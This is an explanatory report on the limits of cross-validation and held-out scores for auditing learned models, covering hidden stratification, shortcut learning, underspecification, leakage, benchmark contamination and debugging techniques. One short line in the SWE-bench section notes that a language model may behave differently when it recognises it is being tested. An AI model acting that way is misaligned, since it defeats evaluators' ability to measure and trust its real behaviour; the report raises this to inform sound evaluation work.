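# Why a cross-validation score cannot audit a learned model, and what interpretability adds to debugging

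## What does a cross-validation score measure?

Machine learning is a way of making programs from examples. To make software that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous, a developer collects photographs that doctors have already labelled and gives them to a learning algorithm, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs agree with most of the labels. The result is a learned model, a program that takes a new photograph and returns an answer. People write the learning algorithm, but the algorithm sets the model's numbers, so nobody has specified how the model should use features such as colour and outline.

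The algorithm learns from examples called training data, and a model's performance on them is poor evidence of how useful it is. A program that only stored each photograph with its label would label all the training photographs correctly but could not label the next patient's. Statisticians call the general problem overfitting. The model fits accidental features of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere, so it does worse on new cases than on the training examples. To guard against this, developers keep some labelled cases out of training and test the finished model on them. The model's average performance on those cases is its held-out score.

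A failure is a wrong output on a particular input, such as when the model classifies one patient's melanoma as harmless. A fault is the cause of failures. In a learned model, the fault may be in the data (one clinic swapped its labels), in the training code (a routine crops off the edge of every picture) or in the rule the model learned. A held-out score counts failures, and one fault can produce hundreds of them or, for a long time, none.

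### Five folds and a sixth model

Suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled cases. If she sets 200 aside for testing, the model learns from fewer cases and the score is based on only 200. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and testing. In the five-fold version, she shuffles the cases and splits them into five groups, or folds, of 200. She trains a model on folds two to five and tests it on fold one. Then she trains a new model from scratch on everything except fold two, tests it on fold two, and does the same for each remaining fold. By the end, every case has been used once for testing and four times for training, and she has five models, each trained on 800 cases and tested on the other 200.

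Say that the five models make 18, 22, 25, 15 and 20 mistakes. That is 100 mistakes on 1,000 cases, so the cross-validation score is an error rate of 10%. For n cases in general,

CV = (1/n) · [ ℓ(g₁(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(g₂(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(gₙ(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here xᵢ is the input of case i, yᵢ is its label, and gᵢ is the model trained without the fold containing case i. In five-fold cross-validation, g₁ to gₙ include only five different models. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is. In the example, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

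The developer then usually discards all five models and deploys a sixth, trained on all 1,000 cases because more data generally makes a better model. No labelled cases are left to test the sixth model on, so the 10% is not its test result.

What one would like to know about a given model g is its expected error, also called its population risk:

R(g) = E[ ℓ(g(X), Y) ]

The expectation E runs over cases (X, Y) from the whole population, most of which nobody has collected. If g stays fixed, its average loss on a single held-out set is an unbiased estimate of R(g). In cross-validation g changes from fold to fold, and the target changes with it. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, define the target as a further average, over all the training sets of a given size that the population might have supplied and over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the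 starting values of a neural network. For the example it is

R₈₀₀(F) = E[ R(F(D)) ]

where F is the learning algorithm and D is a random training set of 800 cases. This is the average quality of the algorithm's products. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, make the same point in other words: the method evaluates a "modeling strategy" and not one fitted model. Any tuning the developer does within a round belongs to F as well, provided that it draws only on that round's training cases.

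The subscript 800 matters a little because the sixth model had 1,000 training cases. Where more data improves the model, the score makes the sixth model look slightly worse than it is, as O'Connell and Speiser (2026) note in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. Ten folds would raise the training size to 900 and shrink the gap. Inferring one particular model's performance from an average over models is a larger step, and extra folds do not help with it.

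### The average model and the one in use

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that in linear regression, for any given set of inputs, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the data. Their proof assumes a straight-line relation between inputs and outcome, normally distributed noise of constant size, ordinary least squares as the learning algorithm and squared error as the loss. Under these assumptions, if the inputs are fixed and the developer's 1,000 cases happen to give her an unusually bad model, she is no more likely to get a bad score, even though she computes it from the same cases.

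The true error depends on the sample only through the fitted coefficients. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes, because adding any linear function of the inputs to all the outcomes leaves every cross-validation error unchanged. By a classical result, the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting, so the true error and the score are too, which proves the theorem. Bates and colleagues restate it with two laboratories that study identical inputs but record different outcomes because of noise. The first laboratory's cross-validation score is no better a guide to the error of its own model than the second's.

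How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Bates and colleagues also showed that when the number of input features grows in proportion to the number of cases, the correlation between the score and the fitted model's error goes to zero, and the score estimates the average error over datasets more precisely than the fitted model's error. With few features and very many cases, the two errors are so close that the distinction doesn't matter in practice. The proofs cover only plain least squares. In simulations, the score tracked the fitted model's error only weakly, both for logistic regression and for regularised models (which are fitted with a penalty on large coefficients). This is some evidence that the result extends beyond least squares, but none of it concerns large neural networks.

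A developer can estimate the error rate of one particular model with a single held-out set. With 1,000 cases, for example, she can train on 800, test on the other 200, and deploy that model without refitting. The estimate then describes the model she deploys, but it is less precise. At an error rate of 10%, the usual standard error is about 2.1 percentage points with 200 test cases, compared with just under 1 point with 1,000 independent test results. If she retrains on all 1,000 cases after the test, the deployed model has not been tested, and the results of Bates and colleagues apply to it again.

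When a model has its own held-out set, its test score can be combined with the average score from the other splits. Pan and colleagues do this by treating the true errors of models from different splits as scattered around a common mean, and they give more weight to whichever score is less noisy. In a test on bicycle hire records, with 80 cases for training and 220 for testing, the model's own score missed its true squared error by 2,050 on average and ordinary cross-validation missed it by 2,040. Two versions of the combined estimate missed by 1,925 and 1,940. The improvement is modest relative to the true value of 17,665, but it means cross-validation does provide some evidence about a single model. However, the method requires a test score for the model itself, which the sixth model does not have.

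### What repeated splitting buys

None of this is a complaint about cross-validation as a way of comparing learning algorithms, where the average over training sets is the very thing a researcher wants. Small samples make that comparison hard. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most heavily used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, hold fewer than 1,000 cases. Their remedy is to split again and again. They draw each division into training and test cases independently at random, in place of dealing out folds, and average the K test scores. The variance of that average follows a formula that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003:

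Var = σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · τ

Here σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits. As K grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches τ. More splits cannot reduce τ, because they all reuse the same finite set of cases. Nadeau and Bengio suggested that τ is roughly σ² times the share of cases held out. With a fifth held out, five splits would bring the variance of the average score down to 0.36σ², and no number of splits could bring it below 0.2σ², so there is little point in running many more.

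Eve and colleagues measured how much repeated splitting improves a score's precision. They set aside a very large batch of labelled cases to estimate each trained model's error almost exactly, then measured how far each small-sample score was from that estimate. They report the improvement as a sample gain, the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to be equally precise. On simulated data with 1,000 training cases, 200 splits gave a gain of about 5 for ridge regression and for a forest of randomised trees, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on random features. On real data (lymph node scans and Yelp reviews), the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. They therefore recommend that practitioners "split repeatedly".

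The advice needs some qualification, because a gain of 5 is about what one would expect from testing on the whole dataset instead of a fifth of it, and ordinary five-fold cross-validation already does that. O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of the score into a part due to which cases were collected, which repetition cannot reduce, and a part due to how the splits fell. A single run of folds tests every case equally often, which removes the leading term of the splitting noise. Independent random splits test some cases several times and others never. By O'Connell and Speiser's formula, five random splits that each hold out a fifth of the cases inflate the testing part of the variance by 80% compared with five folds. Their result assumes that training cases affect the model mostly individually, with little joint effect. Together, the two papers suggest that one run of five folds captures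 most of the benefit for a stable method such as ridge regression, and that repetition is worthwhile for algorithms whose models differ a lot from one training set to the next. Eve and colleagues did find comparable gains when they reran K-fold cross-validation on fresh partitions.

Their gain is designed to measure only the noise of testing. They subtract each model's own true error, which removes differences in quality between trained models, and those differences can be large. On the Yelp reviews, with 3,000 training cases, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70% to 85% of single comparisons, but its mean score was slightly lower because a few of its training runs went badly wrong. Averaging 20 splits recovered the correct order of the means in 56% of runs, against 24% for a single split. Averaging helps someone choose an algorithm, but it doesn't tell someone about to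 deploy one XLM-RoBERTa model whether that model came from a bad run.

Error bars around the score need the same caution. The simple standard error assumes that the n test results are independent, but they are not, because each case is also used to train models that are tested on other cases. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Their correction, nested cross-validation, runs a cross-validation inside each training set and checks the result against cases outside that set. It came much closer to the intended rate in most of their experiments, but required about a thousand times as many model fits.

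### Where the test cases come from

The formulas above all average over one population and assume that the labelled cases are independent draws from it. The score applies to the model's use only if the cases it meets there come from the same population. Shuffling makes the test folds resemble the training folds, but it does not make either resemble next year's patients. If a clinic took all its photographs with one camera and then buys another, the developer can run 200 splits without testing the model on a picture from the new camera. This difference between the tested inputs and those met in use is called distribution shift. More folds and repetitions do not correct for it, because they only make the estimate more precise for the kind of case already in the collection.

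The labels also come from the collection, so the y in the formula is whatever somebody recorded, right or wrong. Eve and colleagues point out that when annotators err systematically, the score estimates agreement with the annotators rather than the true risk. If the doctors at one clinic regularly marked a harmless kind of mole as cancerous, a model that repeats their error scores better than one that corrects it.

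Even if the labels are sound and the population is the right one, the 10% error rate is still one average. A hundred failures in 1,000 cases produce it whether they are spread evenly over the patients or fall almost entirely on 110 people with the same skin type. A model can also be right for a bad reason, or wrong on inputs too rare to noticeably change the average. The developer should read through the hundred failures, but five discarded models made them. Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting tends to help most with algorithms whose models make only weakly correlated errors across splits. For those algorithms, a list of one model's failures is a poor guide to another's. Auditing the sixth model, unlike estimating an average, means finding out which faults this model has, including ones nobody anticipated, which inputs they make it fail on, and why they are there.

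## How can a flawed model earn a high score?

Suppose that a model gives the wrong answer to half the patients in a group that makes up 2% of all cases, and to 3% of everybody else. Its overall error rate is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.94%

A model that errs on 3.94% of the patients in every group has exactly the same score. With the first model, a member of the small group would do as well to toss a coin, and her doctor could not learn that from the score. In general, if the subgroups of a population have shares p₁, p₂, … and the model's error rates on them are R₁, R₂, …, then

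R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …

A subgroup with share p therefore adds at most p to the total error rate, even if the model fails on every member. Suppose the developer repairs the fault completely, so that the small group also has an error rate of 3%. The score improves by 0.94 points. With 1,000 test cases, the score's standard error is about 0.6 points, so she could easily mistake the improvement for chance.

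*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for this problem, in which a class such as "fracture" contains distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. The paper examines a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays with a sensitivity of 0.981, meaning it caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the set. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 0.900 on the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 on the 81 fractures of the femoral neck. By those figures, the model missed about 12 fractures, and about 7 of them were in the femoral neck, which accounts for only an eighth of the fractures.

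A low subgroup score can come from errors in the labels rather than in the model. On a set of limb X-rays labelled only normal or abnormal, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model did much worse on worn joints than on metal implants. But only 60% of the worn joints had been labelled abnormal, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been labelling errors. The researchers also judged the gap unlikely to harm patients, since worn joints are rarely an urgent finding.

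The obvious remedy, reporting a score for each subgroup, works only for subgroups that somebody has recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures in medical imaging do not always correspond to the information most readily available to developers. Some relevant differences are in the image signal itself, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical records do not contain them.

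### Inputs that never reach the test

If a kind of input occurs once in 20,000 cases, a random test set of 10,000 cases will contain none of it with probability

(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61

About 61% of such test sets therefore contain no examples of the rare kind and can't show how the model handles it. Most of the others contain a single example, and a failure on that example changes the score by a hundredth of a percentage point. Yet a model that processes a million cases in use will process about 50 of the rare kind. The developer with 1,000 photographs of moles has a 95% chance of having no examples in her whole collection. If she has none, the model can't learn from the rare kind or be tested on it, however she splits the collection.

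Test sets do put a limit on how common an unseen failure can be. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and after 10,000 it could be 1 in 3,333. To lower the bound to 1 in 20,000, the developer would need 60,000 cases without a failure. Only tests of the relevant kind count toward n. If the hip model had caught all 38 subtle fractures, the bound on its miss rate for them would still have been nearly 8%.

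Weighting every subgroup equally gives small groups more influence on the score but does not add cases to them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting biased image classifiers and uses the average of the group accuracies to choose settings. When calculated on validation data, which is held out for making such choices, this average clearly overestimated performance on the final test. It also led to choosing the wrong setting in a task that involved recognising blond hair in celebrity portraits. If only two validation cases come from a minority group, an extensive search can easily find a model that gets both right by chance.

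People can also exploit a model's flaws by producing rare inputs on purpose. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for Australia's defence research agency, gives the example of image classifiers that have human-level accuracy but misclassify a picture after a tiny change. Such pictures almost never occur in a random sample, so they hardly affect the score, but an attacker can make as many as they like.

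### A marker that outscores the disease

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients on a portable machine that prints a small marker on the film. The presence or absence of the marker matches the diagnosis in 95% of the films. Shuffling spreads the films evenly, so the match is about 95% in every fold. A rule based only on the marker scores 95%. If a rule based on the lungs scores 93%, a developer who goes by cross-validation will choose the marker rule.

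Collecting more films from this hospital makes the mistake more certain. If the two rules err independently, the two-point gap between them is about twice its standard error with 1,000 films and about 19 times its standard error with 100,000.

Even a learning algorithm that maximises the score perfectly may ignore the lungs. Suppose that half the patients are ill, that each rule is equally reliable for the ill and the healthy, and that their errors are independent. The marker is right and the lung rule wrong in 0.95 × 0.07 = 6.65% of all films, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.93 = 4.65%. The most accurate policy is therefore to follow the marker whenever the two disagree. This gives the same answers as the marker alone, so using the lungs as well cannot raise the score.

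At another hospital, half the patients are ill and the machine prints the marker regardless of diagnosis, so the marker rule is right 50% of the time. In general, if the marker matches the diagnosis in a share q of films, the rule's accuracy is q. The lung rule is more accurate at any hospital where q is below 93%, provided the disease looks the same there.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a real case in a public collection of 112,120 chest films. They examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air in the chest cavity. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows clearly on the film. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and found that a large share had no drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained and measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive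 case above a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

Patients already under treatment dominated the overall score because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The model did worst on untreated patients, for whom a detector would matter most. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) cites a similar case in which a skin-lesion model relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Later models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts.

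Researchers can measure the effect of a shortcut more exactly when they set its strength themselves. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape determines its class, and its colour matches the class in a chosen share of training cases. As that share rose to 98%, the model's training accuracy climbed towards 99%. Its accuracy fell to about 14% on test data with the colours reversed, while a rule that used only shape stayed near 85% on both the training and test data.

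A complete reversal is more extreme than most real changes. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a milder test with a model that detects buses and trucks. When the experimenters strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9, the model's accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased data, but its score for trucks on an unbiased test set dropped by 21%.

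A shortcut can be hard to see even in the training results. In Waterbirds, a standard test, most pictures of water birds have a watery background and most pictures of land birds do not. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training on it gives 57.3% accuracy on the worst group. Yet by the end of training, the model's loss no longer separates the pictures that fit the background rule from those that break it. Kumar attributes this to the model handling the first kind by a shared rule and fitting the exceptions one at a time. Applying the same small disturbance to every picture changes the model's answer far more often on these fitted exceptions. The model has never fitted new exceptions, so it has only the background rule to apply to them.

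### Equal scores from different models

If the marker's agreement with the diagnosis fell from 95% to 93%, the marker rule and the lung rule would tie. The held-out data would then give no reason to prefer either rule, so some arbitrary detail of training would determine which one the model learns. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training population but differ in other ways.

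Keevers gives a farming example in which every fertilised plot is in the sun and every unfertilised plot is in the shade. One model of the yields uses a fixed bonus for sunlight plus an effect of fertiliser, while another uses a fertiliser curve and no effect of sunlight. The two models predict the recorded yields equally well but give different predictions for a fertilised plot in the shade.

D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate the mathematics with a simple epidemic model. It has two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the average number of days D they stay infectious. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. In the standard version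 of the model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is about 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, some equally good fits predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value for D determined which fit the procedure returned.

For neural networks, they trained many copies of the same network on the same data and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, they evaluated each copy on stress tests, which are test sets built to probe a particular kind of behaviour.

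Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. Their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict how accurate it would be on damaged pictures. The standard deviation depended on the type of damage and was only 0.3 points for changes in brightness. A much stronger classifier, which scored 86.2%, showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

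D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, using images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test, and chance would rarely produce such a gap, even allowing for the smaller number of new images (287, compared with 3,712). Their evidence on skin disease is weaker. Accuracy within particular skin types varied between copies, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation, except possibly for one skin type.

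They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT by running general training on text five times, then task-specific training twenty times on each result. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To detect a shortcut based on gender, they compared how similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions and 0.3 in others. This correlation was only weakly related to held-out accuracy, so a version did not need the stereotype to score well.

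The copies in these experiments differed, so the seed must have affected what they learned. If the data alone had forced them to take a shortcut, as in the 95% example, they would all have taken the same one and failed in the same way. Because copies differ, a developer can sometimes choose the one that does best on a stress test without giving up any held-out accuracy. But an audit applies only to the trained copy it examined. If the developer retrains with a new seed, as she does when she produces the sixth model after cross-validation, she cannot assume that the findings carry over. The networks in the study date from 2020 or earlier, so the differences may not be the same size in current systems.

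### When the yardstick is wrong

In the examples so far, the score fairly estimated average performance on the population that supplied the data, but a score can also be wrong about that population. The most common cause is leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model by a route that won't exist when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, study leakage in research that uses a model's score as evidence for a scientific claim, where it can lead to a false finding.

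Ordinary shuffling is enough to cause one. Suppose that the 1,000 photographs of moles come from 250 patients, with four pictures of one mole from each. The developer shuffles the photographs into five folds of 200. For any test photograph, the chance that the other three pictures of that mole landed in the same fold is

(199/999) × (198/998) × (197/997) ≈ 0.8%

For the remaining 99% of test photographs, the model had trained on another picture of the same mole with the same label. A model that simply recognized moles it had seen in training could score very well and be useless for new patients. The developer can avoid this by assigning all of a patient's photographs to the same fold.

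Keevers describes similar choices for other kinds of data. Predicting the marks of pupils at schools outside the data requires holding out whole schools. Measurements over time require training on the past and testing on what came later, because neighbouring days resemble each other. Even this works only if the world stays the same. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from search terms, reproduced the official American figures in 2007 but got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012. The exact reason is unclear, though Keevers suspects changes in the search engine and in people's behaviour.

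Large language models have their own leakage problem because they are trained on much of the public internet, which includes public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real issues in open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem's description and writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check the change. AI companies widely used the score to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop doing so.

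OpenAI's staff audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features that the description did not include. The audited problems were difficult ones, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500, but the 82 flawed problems still make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

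The auditors also looked for contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data. They had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Separately, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly request, and the model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter, which it had learned from the software's release notes. Because bad tests lowered scores while contamination raised them, the same score could reflect different mixtures of skill and memory. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

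OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. A later audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew the recommendation. In some tasks, the tests covered so little of the requested change that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found this flaw in 9.4% of the tasks and an automated pipeline with a final human check found it in 4.1%, which suggests that benchmark flaws are hard to judge.

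A language model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Even a sound benchmark would then measure only how the model behaves during tests.

### Accuracy on the line

A serious objection is that if high scores often concealed shortcuts, the highest-scoring models should do badly on data from new places, and often they don't. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared a wide range of models on ordinary held-out data and on shifted data, including new versions of standard photograph collections, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on axes stretched at both ends, the models fell close to a straight line, so models that were better on the familiar data were also better on the new data. This held across different network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

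The finding is good evidence that a held-out score is useful for choosing between models, but much weaker evidence that the chosen model is sound. For example, three models with held-out accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% could have accuracies of 50%, 58% and 66% at a new hospital. The two sets of accuracies would be perfectly correlated, even though the best model's accuracy had dropped by 24 percentage points.

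The line is also compatible with underspecification, because Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose scores were nearly the same. A trend that holds from 60% to 90% may not be enough to tell apart fifty models that all score 75.9%.

The line does not appear everywhere, either. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially damaged pictures and for tissue slides from several hospitals. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies noisy data as another source of exceptions. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular test sets do not include the changes that would make a shortcut harmful. If the marker still matches the diagnosis at the second hospital, a test there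 cannot expose a model that depends on it.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a second team with the same lead author, looked for failures hidden by the overall correlation. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell normal from abnormal, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across all the X-rays in the fifth collection, held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new collection had a correlation of 0.86. The team recorded which X-rays each model classified correctly, then used an optimisation procedure to search for a large subset on which the correlation was as low as possible. They found 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with better held-out scores tended to do worse on them.

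A search for a reversal might succeed by chance, so the team checked the subset on models not used in the search. They also ran the search on some families of network and checked the result on others. The effect weakened but remained. Random subsets of the films kept the positive correlation, and the films that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. Patients with certain conditions of the lung lining accounted for 68% of the selected films, compared with 61% of the whole collection. That suggests some medical pattern but does not identify the feature that led to the models' errors.

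The effect varied widely between datasets. About half the test set showed a clearly negative correlation in a collection of online comments, but only 6% did in a collection of drawings and photographs. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested general vision-language models without training them on the task, the correlation stayed positive on the selected subsets. They don't treat this as proof of robustness, because the benchmarks may have been in those models' training data, or both halves of the comparison may have been equally new to the models. An earlier version of the abstract stated that the line "is often" a product of pooling unlike cases, but the published conference version weakened this to "can be".

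Average accuracy at a new hospital has the same weakness as average accuracy at the first, because neither shows an auditor who is affected by the errors. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a feature isn't a shortcut at the new hospital if it improves overall accuracy there. That argument is reasonable for a manager who wants the fewest total errors, but it doesn't address how those errors are distributed.

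### A correct score with an unknown cause

Finally, because the score is an average, it cannot show where the model fails. This is true even if the test set is large, the labels are correct, there is no data leakage, and the cases come from the population in which the model will be used.

A list of the failures is more useful. The radiologist's reading of the missed pneumothoraces led to separate scores for cases with a drain (0.94) and without one (0.77). But those scores don't show why the model did worse without a drain. The model may treat the drain as a sign of the disease, or it may have had too few undrained cases to learn from, since they were the minority. Undrained collapses may be smaller and fainter on film, and so harder for any reader. The labels may also be less reliable for films without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected the model to do better on drained cases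 because there were more of them, the drain was easy to see and the labels were better.

Each explanation requires a different repair. If the model relies on the tube, the developer could train it on films with the tube masked. If there were too few undrained cases, she needs to collect more, and if their labels are wrong, a radiologist needs to read the films again. If undrained collapses are fainter, she may need sharper images. Any of these causes could produce the gap between 0.94 and 0.77, so measuring the gap more precisely would not help her choose a repair.

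## How do the steps of ordinary debugging carry over to a learned model?

A developer with a list of failures and several possible causes faces a problem familiar to programmers. Ko's *Debugging*, a chapter of a software engineering textbook, describes debugging as a search that begins with a failure report and ends with a change to the program that removes the cause. Ko calls this cause a "defect", which means the same as "fault" in this report. The table lists the usual debugging steps and their nearest equivalents for a learned model.

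| Step | Written program | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a failure | The output conflicts with the requirements | A label or somebody's judgement has to stand in for requirements |
| Reproduce it | Run the same input again | The same, unless the model samples its outputs; then the failure has a rate |
| Shrink the input | Delete parts while the failure persists | Deletion still works, but the right answer may change along with the input |
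| Locate the fault | Trace the output back to a line | Almost every weight contributes to every output |
| Explain it | Say why that line gives the wrong result | Say what the model learned and why training led to it |
| Correct it | Edit the line | Change the code or data and retrain, or alter the weights |
| Re-test | Rerun the old tests | Rerun them all, since retraining can change any output |

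### Noticing, reproducing and shrinking a failure

If a payroll program deducts tax twice, anyone can look up the correct deduction and see the failure. Ko points out that a program has defects only to the extent that its requirements are clear. Developers turn to machine learning largely where they can't write the requirements down. No document specifies which arrangements of pixels are melanomas, for example. Testers call whatever determines the right output an "oracle". A biopsy may be the oracle for a mole, but Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) stress in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* that when a filter sorts one person's mail, only that person can be the oracle. When the oracle is undecided, for example about whether a summary left out something important, it is also unsettled whether the model failed.

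A failure is often easier to reproduce in a learned model than in ordinary software, because the output of a classifier with fixed weights normally depends only on the input. Failures in large language models are harder to reproduce, because these models usually pick each word at random from computed probabilities. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time, the developer must run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Comparing two versions takes more runs. If a repair cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5%, she needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

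Training adds randomness, so in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) train each version of a network ten times and average the results before deciding whether a change has repaired anything.

Programmers can shrink a failing input automatically. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. The paper's algorithm, delta debugging, splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input without it. If a smaller input still crashes the browser, the algorithm continues with that one, and if none does, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining element would prevent the crash. In 57 tests, it reduced the page to a single tag, the one that opens a selection menu.

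The method needs a test that can detect the failure on any fragment. A crash looks the same on every page, and when a test's outcome is unclear, the algorithm records it as unresolved and moves on. If a model failed on 5% of runs, each of the 57 tests would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the failure, or 3,363 runs in total.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tried a similar procedure, input reduction, on three neural networks of the time. They measured the importance of word i as the confidence the model loses without it,

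g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer y. They then removed the least important word again and again for as long as the answer stayed the same. One model had to answer questions about a passage on Nikola Tesla. It answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with confidence 0.78. Reduction left the single word "did", to which the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

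Such remnants were typical. Questions about passages shrank to 2.3 words on average, and human readers' scores on them fell from 81 to 32. People were also shown reduced inputs beside versions with words deleted at random. They had little preference between the two on two of the three tasks, but on the third, questions about pictures, they chose the reduced version 62% of the time. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, because training had never required the models to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average remnant of a question grew to about 5 words, with no loss of accuracy.

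Input reduction therefore preserves the output but not necessarily the reason for it. A browser may also crash for a new reason on a shortened page, but the programmer can check whether it stopped at the same place in the code. There is no comparable check when a question has been reduced to the word "did". That question also has no right answer, so the reduced input can't count as a failure or a success.

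The steps that lead to the reduced input can still be informative. In one example, the model correctly answered a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, using a passage that also gave another team's practice ground. Reduction removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence barely changed. This suggests that its answer depended little on which team the question named, and a developer could test that by asking about the other team. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) uses reduction in this way to look for the causes of a sentiment classifier's errors. It also notes that reduction requires meaningful confidence values on unfamiliar input, and found them good enough for most of the examples it discusses.

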